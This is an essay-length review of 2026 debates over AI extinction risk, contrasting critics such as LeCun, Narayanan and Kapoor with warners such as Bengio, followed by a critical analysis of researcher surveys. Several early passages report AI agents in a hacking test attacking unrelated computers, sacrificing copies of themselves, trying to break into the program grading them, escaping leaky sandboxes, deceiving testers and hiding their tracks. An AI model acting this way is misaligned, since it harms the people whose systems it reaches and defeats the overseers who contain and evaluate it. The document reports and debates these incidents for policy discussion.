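LeCun reads the incidents of 2026 the same way. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says he has "zero concerns" about them and calls them "totally preventable". He describes the sandboxes, or closed test environments, that OpenAI meant to keep its agents in as "leaky and horribly designed", and says many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher made a similar complaint that week, but considered the weakness a main reason why AI might do great harm.

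LeCun is probably right about the sandboxes. He is less convincing when he says that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do". OpenAI had asked them to do well on a hacking test. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* lists three things the agents did unasked, according to METR's investigation: they attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed, and tried to break into the program grading them. LeCun's description fits only in the sense that developers had rewarded high scores and the agents pursued them. Bengio and Christiano would call that a failure of alignment. The two sides are largely describing the same event, but they differ over whether better barriers would also hold against more capable systems.

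According to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach 'deeply concerning'*, Bengio called the attack on Hugging Face "a wake-up call" because controlled tests had shown for months that agents would cheat and deceive to reach goals nobody intended. He expected more such attacks if development continued on its present path.

The limits of language models are also less reassuring than LeCun suggests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on language models and did not need human-level intelligence to do it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has doubted these models for years, sees their unreliability as a reason for concern, not reassurance. His *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), published in October after reports of a fairly serious incident at Anthropic, compared such agents to cars with defective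 brakes and called for companies to withdraw them until they could be fixed.

If LeCun's preferred design succeeds, his point about language models will no longer be a reason for reassurance, and safety will depend on whether designers can state objectives that capture everything they care about. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors argued in *Science* that the rewards developers specify usually capture only part of it. In principle, LeCun's machine would address this by checking its plans against fixed limits before acting, but nobody has tested this safeguard on a system as capable as the one he hopes to build.

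### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor first set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that people should treat AI as a tool whose effects they can shape, rather than as something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

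Their economic argument is that a new ability has to pass through several steps before it has large effects. A model might read scans better than any radiologist, but somebody has to turn it into a product, hospitals have to change their routines, and regulators have to approve it. Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that the large effects would therefore take decades, not months or years. He also said existential threats were a valid subject of research and that he was not an AI sceptic.

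A criminal can skip most of these steps, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their economics but thought that the dangers of AI justified extraordinary government action. For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a separate argument about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

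Narayanan and Kapoor consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for harms that others commit, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They accept that such measures can be justified, but they require a stronger case for them. They also doubt that these measures would work. Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, since its methods are well known and publicly available models are only months behind the best ones. To keep a dangerous ability from spreading, a government would have to restrict published models, then license new ones, and then add further controls as the technology spread. If all this gained only a few months, Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put the effort into defences.

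Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of how defenses can adjust is computer security. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found far more software flaws than any person could. Defenders had better access to their own systems than attackers did, and they made the tools a routine part of protecting them. In biology, suppliers could screen orders for synthetic genetic material and governments could track dangerous substances, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that such adjustments are painless. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

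They acknowledge a political weakness in the plan. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they call the American government's record on it underwhelming. The case for relying on existing institutions is much weaker if those institutions have not done this work.

Another reply is that AI will stop being normal. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group expected AI to begin improving itself recursively within 2 to 10 years, and thought the resulting systems would make arguments about what AI cannot do irrelevant. Narayanan accepts part of this. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture he published in AI as Normal Technology in July 2026, he said the framework holds "unless and until there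 is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as a possible cause.

Narayanan does not think such a break is near. In September 2026 he commented on Anthropic's figures for automated research, which Chan and colleagues also cite, and argued that handing a task to AI is several steps away from faster progress and further still from an intelligence explosion. At many software companies AI already writes nearly all the code, yet they still need programmers and their customers have seen no clear improvement. In science, individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify precisely, and people to keep the hard-to-define work between tasks. Their slowness would hold back the whole process. He welcomes this because it gives them chances to check what AI is doing,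 which full recursive self-improvement would remove.

METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), by Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. If the spending explains the gain, the gain isn't evidence of a self-improving loop. METR's finding also concerns well-specified tasks, the kind that Narayanan expects AI to master. Refuting him would require showing that AI can choose research directions and judge results well enough to make people unnecessary.

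### Harms already being done

Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major wrote the 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which warned that language models imitate the form of text without understanding it and reproduce prejudices in their training data. The 2023 pause letter cited the paper as evidence of profound risks. On 31 March 2023, the four published a reply disagreeing with the letter's account of those risks.

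The four began with harms that people were already suffering: companies underpaid the workers who prepared training data, took writers' and artists' work without permission, and flooded the internet with synthetic text and images. They argued that people and companies cause these harms, so talk of powerful digital minds hides who is responsible. Such talk, they said, also leads the public and politicians to focus on an imagined future. They therefore asked for regulation that would force companies to be open about their data and systems and hold them accountable for the results.

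Mitchell, who had led Google's AI ethics team, made the same criticism of Hinton when he left Google in May 2023. She was upset that he had not spoken out during his years of influence there, especially after the company forced out Gebru in 2020. According to TRT World, she said that discrimination, hate speech and sexual images made without consent were hurting people now, and that "he's skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off". The same article quotes Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper behind most current language models and whose company Hinton had invested in. Gomez thought that talk of extinction was harming practical policy.

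*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the complaints researchers on each side made about the other. Critics of the extinction warnings said that the people who issued them assigned probabilities without evidence and came mostly from a narrow, wealthy and highly educated group. Some traced the whole concern to a family of ideologies they considered corrupt. Those who feared extinction replied that their critics often used insults in place of arguments, and that fixing only present harms might be like rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic. They also disputed the claim that existential risk was getting an unfair share of the funding.

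Bristow and colleagues found that these exchanges reflect both a factual disagreement about how likely people are to build agents they cannot control and a difference in values. Someone who gives priority to those who are worst off now can reach different conclusions from someone who counts all future people equally, even if they agree on every probability.

The argument from present harms makes a strong case about responsibility but shows little about future dangers, since a biased hiring program does not make a loss of control less likely. Many people who issue warnings take both kinds of harm seriously. TRT World noted that Bengio had worried for years about jobs, automated weapons and biased data, and the plan in *Science* includes research on bias. Experiments on public opinion can test whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms.

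Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, applied the argument about responsibility to the Hugging Face attack. Replying to Bengio's post about the attack, she said it was a mistake to call an agent reckless when a company had designed it, released it and failed to contain it. She takes an agent's deception of its testers as evidence about the developer's safety measures, not as evidence that the agent has a will of its own. The Indian Express quotes her warning that companies can present such incidents as unavoidable accidents of progress and so escape blame for spending too little on containment.

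Dignum's argument about who should pay for the damage is persuasive, but it is less useful for preventing the next incident, since a company that accepts full liability still has to find out why its agents cheat. She thinks technical solutions should come with enforcement.

Mitchell has moved closer to one of the conclusions of scientists who warn about advanced AI, but for different reasons. In February 2025, she and three colleagues at Hugging Face published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, which argues, without relying on predictions of superintelligence, that the risk to people grows as they give up control to an agent.

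### Warnings that might protect large companies

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. George Stigler argued in 1971 that this usually happens. Applied to AI, the argument begins with the cost of compliance. Suppose that tests and audits cost every developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that takes in $40 million.

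Rules can burden open models even more. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot monitor or recall the copies that people download. A law that required monitoring after release could therefore amount to a ban on publishing weights. A few companies would then decide which models everyone else may use, and the critics say those companies know this when they warn about danger.

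LeCun considers centralized control of AI more dangerous than anything an AI might do on its own initiative. "I think capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", he said in a November 2026 report by TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington state. His reason was that AI will filter the information people receive. According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, he also fears that large companies will influence the rules to protect themselves from new competitors.

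Ng questioned the motives behind the warnings more directly. In September 2026 he described the renewed warnings as a "wave of PR" that probably had similar purposes to earlier waves, which he thought were partly meant to influence regulation. He called talk of extinction "much more science fiction than science", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'*. He accepted that cyberattacks were a real danger and wanted the industry to work on better testing and safeguards.

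LeCun and Ng both signed the joint statement on AI safety and openness that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley Park summit. The signatories acknowledged that people can misuse open models, but argued that public access and scrutiny usually make technology safer and that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power.

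The charge of bad faith has weaker support. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his posts. Coxon also said that some executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private. LeCun's criticisms are also hard to reconcile with Ng's. He calls Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei means what he says, and he considers the talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Moreover, Hinton and Bengio do not run AI companies.

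Scientists who reject the warning can have interests at stake too. LeCun's new company is the kind of smaller rival that costly rules would hurt, and he used to work for Meta, which had promoted open models. These interests don't refute his argument, just as Anthropic's don't refute Amodei's.

The risk of capture remains even if every warning is sincere. In September 2026 Amodei asked for a waiver from competition law so that AI companies could agree to limit their rate of progress. Similar agreements in other industries would be cartels. Altman said the companies need not wait for a waiver, and The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* lists Hassabis among those who agreed on a slower pace. A public authority could set the limits instead, which is roughly what Karpf (2026) prefers in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition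 makes serious harm more likely, but he would not let Anthropic set the speed because it is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The risk of capture can therefore be a reason for stronger public regulation as well as for lighter rules.

### Where critics and warners agree

In a May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they and people who do not consider AI a normal technology both support transparency, auditing, and safe harbours that protect outside researchers from legal action when they test a company's systems. They complain that the federal government has acted on none of these measures. Bristow and colleagues likewise found that researchers concerned with present harms and those concerned with extinction often backed the same policies, and that both groups thought technology companies did not take responsibility seriously.

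In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025). The forecasters still expected that AI might bring superintelligence within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor still expected gradual change. According to a machine-written abstract of the article, both groups wanted independent audits, no AI in sole control of critical systems, and no self-improvement without monitoring. Narayanan confirmed the last point in a September 2026 note, where he said he thinks a closed loop of self-improvement is a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a model uses. Chan and colleagues, who fear such a loop much more, also want governments to monitor it.

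Dignum's remedies overlap heavily with the plan that Bengio and Hinton supported in *Science*. She wants companies to test systems before release, report incidents, pay for foreseeable harm, and meet enforceable conditions before they give a system new autonomy. LeCun's complaint about leaky sandboxes implies the same fix as the containment letter of October 2026, although he did not sign it, as The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* noted. Someone who blames the incidents on bad engineering could still want a public body to check that engineering.

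Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and copies patients' records from a hospital. LeCun would look for the flaw in the sandbox, and Dignum would look for the managers who approved the test. Bengio would also want to know why the agent tried to get out. All of them would need an accurate report of what happened, so they can agree on incident reporting much more easily than on a theory of the danger.

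The agreement does not extend to proposals to stop building or publishing models. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* quotes David Krueger, whom Hendrycks credited with the idea for the 2023 extinction statement, as saying that "regulation is not enough" and that the world needs an indefinite moratorium on frontier AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask him where the restrictions stop, and whether they would also cover published models and the movement of researchers between countries.

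### Critics after the summer of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their minds most openly. In September 2026, they listed what they had got wrong in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). They had paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing because they had focused on products in wide use. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed how unevenly AI's abilities develop, so they underestimated how fast it could improve at hacking.

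They now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack but will not be enough for more capable agents. They would put additional money into control, which means preventing an agent from doing harm whatever its goals, before alignment. They also want standards for how AI companies are run, which they call a key way to "pace the frontier", borrowing Amodei's phrase. These standards would change how companies work without setting a maximum rate of progress.

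Kapoor and Narayanan have kept their main thesis. They think the incidents support their continuity hypothesis, the view that dangerous behaviour will appear while it is still fairly harmless. The agents did limited damage, hid their tracks badly and provoked a fierce public reaction. This is a reasonable reading, but the evidence is selective, because an agent that hid its tracks well would not have been recorded.

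LeCun and Ng have not changed their positions, and Ng said that he was "quite dismayed" by the new warnings. Marcus has taken a harder line, but he had already signed the pause letter in 2023. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, still includes their 2024 argument that probabilities of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Their revision is therefore about hacking and company behaviour, and does not support estimates such as Hinton's or Christiano's.

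The table compares these critics with scientists who take the danger of losing control more seriously.

| Scientist | View of the danger | Regulation | Slowing down | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Not worried about extinction; fears centralised control of AI | Fears that large companies will shape the rules | Thinks better design would have prevented the incidents | Forlini, October 2026; TVW, November 2026 |
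| Andrew Ng | Extinction is closer to science fiction; cyberattacks are real | Suspects that warnings aim to influence it | Prefers work on testing and safeguards | Asianet Newsable, September 2026 |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Cyberattacks are urgent; wider effects will be gradual | Liability and standards for how companies are run | Through those standards | Kapoor and Narayanan, September 2026 |
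| Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender | Companies are harming people now | Transparency and accountability | Rejected the pause letter's reasoning | Reply to the pause letter, March 2023 |
| Margaret Mitchell | Risk grows with an agent's autonomy | Transparency and accountability, in the 2023 reply | Would not develop fully autonomous agents | Her paper with three colleagues, February 2025 |
| Virginia Dignum | Companies test and contain AI badly | Required tests, incident reports and liability | Conditions before new autonomy | The Indian Express, July 2026 |
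| Gary Marcus | Nobody can trust current agents | Treat them like defective cars | Withdraw open-ended agents until fixed | Marcus, October 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | Hacking, biological weapons and deception need testing | An American standards body | Agrees on a slower pace | His framework, July 2026; The Indian Express, September 2026 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Agents' cheating will lead to more attacks | An international body for containment | Signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence | The Indian Express, July 2026; The News International, October 2026 |
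| Geoffrey Hinton | AI could end humanity | An international body for containment | Signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence | The News International, October 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | High risk of an AI takeover within three years | Transparency and shared safety standards | Slow down now | 80,000 Hours, November 2026 |
| David Krueger | AI "could kill us all" | Not enough by itself | Immediate, indefinite moratorium | The Indian Express, September 2026 |

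A scientist's view of extinction risk does not reliably predict their other positions. Marcus would take products off the market because they are unreliable, and Mitchell would rule out a whole class of agents without predicting superintelligence.

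## What AI researchers in general say in surveys

Hundreds of scientists have signed warnings about advanced AI, and others have publicly rejected them, but counting names does not show what the whole field thinks. A list of signatories includes only people who agree, not everyone who could have signed, so it does not show what percentage of the field agrees. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* had more than 350 names when it came out in May 2023. That year, at least 19,000 researchers published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Even if all 350 signatories had come from that group, they would have been less than 2 percent of it.

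Collections of interviews have the same weakness. In autumn 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit, published conversations with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom spoke openly about extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade acknowledged that it found the interviewees through its own contacts, that mostly people with something to say agreed to talk, and that it interviewed a disproportionate number of safety staff.

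Researchers who run a survey choose the group first and then invite its members, including those who disagree. The results still depend on who replies and on the exact questions.

### Asking for a probability

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI venues four times. It had 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in autumn 2023. AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026), the project sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it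 had invited by mistake.

Respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The question, like the term "existential risk", covers more than extinction, so headlines that mention only extinction misreport it.

The median, or middle answer, was 10 percent. Some researchers gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 18.3 percent. AI Impacts also gave some respondents differently worded versions of the question. Across all three versions, 51 percent of the 1,489 people who answered put the probability at 10 percent or more, and about a quarter put it at 25 percent or more.

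The median was 5 percent in 2023, so it doubled in little more than a year, but opinion probably changed less than that suggests. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5 and 10, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few respondents change their minds. The mean rose only about two points, from the 16.2 percent that *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives for 2023.

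Researchers disagree widely about the risk. In the 2023 survey, the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in the 2024 survey a quarter of respondents gave 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more. His figures also mean that about three quarters gave at least 1 percent, which is a high chance for an outcome as bad as extinction, so his conclusion that the field cannot agree on anything is a little too strong.

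In 2023, 68.3 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists still saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

The answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published the 2024 results, and respondents gave them before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Portfolio adds that the sample probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts looked for participants.

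Cybernews, an online publication, has more recent answers but a much weaker sample. It questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than 40 percent of them saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe this century. Even with a random sample of that size, a 40 percent result would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points in either direction. Cybernews also accepted preprint authors, whose papers had not yet been reviewed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. And "catastrophe" can mean something much less severe than the outcomes AI Impacts asked about. The poll therefore cannot show whether the summer's incidents made researchers more or less worried than in 2024.

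### Asking what worries researchers most

A team at University College London got a very different result by asking an open question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent prioritized existential risks. The team concluded that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and that researchers' worries are more ordinary than the headlines suggest.

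This result is compatible with the one from AI Impacts. Suppose a researcher sees a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction this century, and is almost certain that forged videos will disrupt her country's next election. AI Impacts would count her among its 51 percent because of the probability she gives for extinction. But if O'Donovan's team asked for her biggest worry, she might well name the videos, and it would then leave her out of its 3 percent.

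Half the respondents to the AI Impacts survey put the chance of an existential disaster at 10 percent or more. But when respondents rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, misinformation ranked highest. According to Portfolio, 83 percent saw reason for substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, and 77 percent about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. For powerful AI with badly set goals, the figure was 46 percent.

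In late 2025, MIT researchers asked 272 experts, including policy advisers as well as AI researchers, to pick the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for the next five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. The panel still judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the definition of a catastrophe included losses above 100 billion US dollars. That threshold is far lower than extinction, which helps explain why the panel rated so many risks above 10 percent.

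It is still odd to give extinction a 10 percent chance and worry more about fake news. The Asilomar principles weigh a harm by its size as well as its probability, and by that reasoning extinction should come first. Many researchers may give a figure when asked for one without firmly believing it. Or they may believe it but worry more about what is close and familiar, as drivers worry more about traffic than about a fatal crash. The surveys cannot separate these explanations.

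These results rule out two popular readings, that the 51 percent who gave a high probability are all preoccupied with extinction and that the 97 percent who named another worry have dismissed it. The full title of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, co-author Karanam's account of the London survey, includes the answer "our survey suggests not." That conclusion goes further than the survey question supports, because respondents could name only one worry.

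### Asking for agreement with a statement

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how strongly they agreed or disagreed with nine statements. He invited 1,090 people, and 111 answered. Most of those he invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship he belonged to.

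In his abstract, he reports that 78 percent of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". But 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate such risks. Because the two figures add up to 121 percent, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone who agrees with a mild survey statement, or signs a short joint statement, can consistently think that the danger deserves attention and that others exaggerate it.

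The other answers show how divided the respondents were:

- 42 percent thought that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about
- 51 percent expected sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control
- 35 percent thought that people could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly

Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew least about the theory behind the warnings. For example, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that survival and resources are useful for almost any goal, which Hawking explained to Reddit users in 2015. Field suggests that explaining such concepts better would help. That would be right if people were unconcerned because they had never met the arguments, but people also tend not to read about subjects they find unconvincing, so low concern may explain the unfamiliarity.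 The pattern is also stronger because his sample included safety researchers, who were bound to know the terms.

The table compares the wordings and the results.

| Survey | Respondents | Question or statement | Form of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | 1,321 of the 2,778 researchers | Probability that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | A percentage | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
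| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,489 of the 1,580 researchers | The same outcome, in three wordings | A percentage | 51% gave at least 10% |
| Field, 2025 | 111 AI experts | Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Five levels of agreement | 78% agreed |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2026 | Over 4,000 AI researchers | The one thing about AI that most worries them | Their own words | 3% gave priority to existential risks |
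| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | 272 experts from several fields | The three kinds of risk that most concern them for 2025–2030 | Three choices from a list of 24 | 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer |
| Cybernews, October 2026, in Alliancy | 103 AI researchers | Probability that AI causes a catastrophe this century | A probability | Over 40% gave at least 10% |

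Wording matters even when two questions seem to mean the same thing. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for tasks but in 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the gap. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them more cautious.

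The answer format also affected the forecasts. For the question about tasks, Grace's team asked half of the respondents to name the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined answers implied a 50 percent chance in 34 years. If a change of format can double a forecast, a single percentage for the risk of extinction also needs wide margins.

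### The people who did not reply

About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts and Field invited did not respond. If their views differ from those of the people who did, the results misrepresent the invited group as a whole, however carefully the questions were written.

He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (10.2 percent) replied. He reports in the abstract that 78 percent of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned, but the figure in his results table is 77 percent. If 78 percent is correct, about 87 respondents agreed and 24 did not.

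- If none of the 979 agree, the share among everyone invited is 87 ÷ 1,090, or 8 percent.
- If all of them agree, it is (87 + 979) ÷ 1,090, or 98 percent.

Without assumptions about the missing people, the survey therefore shows only that the share is between 8 and 98 percent. Fewer than 111 people may have rated the statements. Field reports that 66.3 percent of respondents were academics, 16.3 percent worked in industry, 9.3 percent were safety researchers and 8.1 percent did something else. No whole number of people out of 111 gives 66.3 percent, but 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86 match all four figures. With 86 respondents, the limits would be 6 and 98 percent.

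The true share is unlikely to be near either end of the range. It would be 8 percent only if every concerned person had replied but just 24 of the 1,003 others had, which would make concerned people about 42 times as likely to answer. Opinions about AI may influence who opens a survey, but so do deadlines, spam filters and old email addresses, which affect worried and unworried people alike.

A moderate bias is more plausible. Let *s* be the share of respondents who agree, and suppose that people who agree are *k* times as likely to reply as people who don't. The share among everyone invited is then

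*s* ÷ (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

If researchers who agree were twice as likely to reply as those who disagree, the survey's 78 percent would imply a true share of 64 percent. If they were three times as likely, the true share would be 54 percent. If those who disagree were instead three times as likely to reply, it would be 91 percent. Field also recruited 8 safety researchers, but even if all of them agreed, leaving them out would lower the result only from 78 to about 76 percent.

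In a January 2024 forum discussion titled *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano made a similar estimate for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. If researchers concerned about the risk had been three times as likely to answer, he wrote, the 40 percent who gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10 percent chance would fall to about 20 percent. Correcting for the same bias would reduce the 51 percent from December 2024 to about 26 percent. Either would still be a large minority of the field, but newspapers could no longer report that half of AI researchers hold this view.

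### Criticism of the AI Impacts surveys

When AI Impacts published its 2023 survey results, many headlines said researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the survey was speculative and might have been biased towards alarm. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the whole method because they think asking scientists for the probability of a catastrophe, or the date of a technical milestone, hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science.

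Others suspect the opposite bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. People who doubt that AI will achieve much are less likely to make a career of it. Optimists may expect powerful AI sooner, which could make them more worried about losing control of it or more hopeful about its benefits, so the effect on their estimates of extinction risk is hard to predict.

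AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods addresses the suspicion that the result depends on one question. Everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two questions about outcomes comparable to extinction, and AI Impacts used four wordings in all. One was about "extremely bad outcomes", with human extinction as an example. The median answer was 5 percent for three wordings and 10 percent for the other, and AI Impacts concludes that the finding is robust.

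This is a good answer to the complaint about wording. It cannot settle the problem of non-response, because the same group answered all four versions, and their consistency is no evidence about the people who ignored the invitation. It also does not answer the objection from O'Donovan's team, because all four wordings ask about the same kind of disaster and none lets respondents raise a different worry. The 2024 results do show the variety the team wants to see, provided newspapers report the whole range of answers along with the median.

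### Whether AI researchers forecast well

Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical influences on AI's future. So far, the technology itself has mostly advanced faster than the respondents predicted.

In 2016, researchers' combined forecast was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. According to Portfolio, that date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. New evidence should lead a well-calibrated forecaster to revise in both directions, so three revisions toward earlier dates suggest that researchers kept underestimating progress. In 2023 they also expected AI to take another 22 years to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. That forecast is hard to reconcile with Christiano's claim, three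 years later, that AI had just made more progress in mathematics in a month than in the previous decade.

Other groups have done no better, apart from the heads of AI companies. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting political events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* likewise found that AI models had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations on standard tests.

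Expertise in AI therefore seems to help people predict what AI will be able to do, but not enough to make their predictions accurate. Experts also disagree with one another. In a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical puzzles, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only a 30 percent chance.

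Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, which is a reason to raise estimates of extinction risk. But these errors do not show that researchers' estimates are too low, because the outcome also depends on whether safety methods work and what governments do. IDM reports that participants in an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament put the chance of AI wiping out humanity this century at about 3 percent. That is well below AI Impacts' median of 10 percent, but part of the difference may come from AI Impacts' question, which also counted permanent disempowerment and, in its general version, set no deadline.

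### Slowing down and safety research

Researchers are split over the pace of AI development. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked them which global rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34 percent chose a faster rate, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. The share who chose a much slower rate rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 9 percent.

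Field asked when people should build AGI, which he defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Of his respondents, 23 percent said as fast as possible, 28 percent said soon but not at full speed, 42 percent said "eventually, but not soon", and 7 percent said never. About half did not want AGI soon, but very few would rule it out permanently, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares would if it were built with present methods.

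The Cybernews poll of October 2026 found more support for restraint. According to Alliancy, nearly 40 percent of its 103 respondents wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, another 15.7 percent wanted a temporary pause, and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace. Opinion may have changed after the Hugging Face attack and the public appeals of September, but the difference could also come from the questions. Cybernews asked only about the most powerful models, whereas AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general. A researcher who wants better medical software quickly and larger frontier models slowly could answer "faster" to AI Impacts and "slower" to Cybernews. Measuring a change would require asking a comparable sample the same question again.

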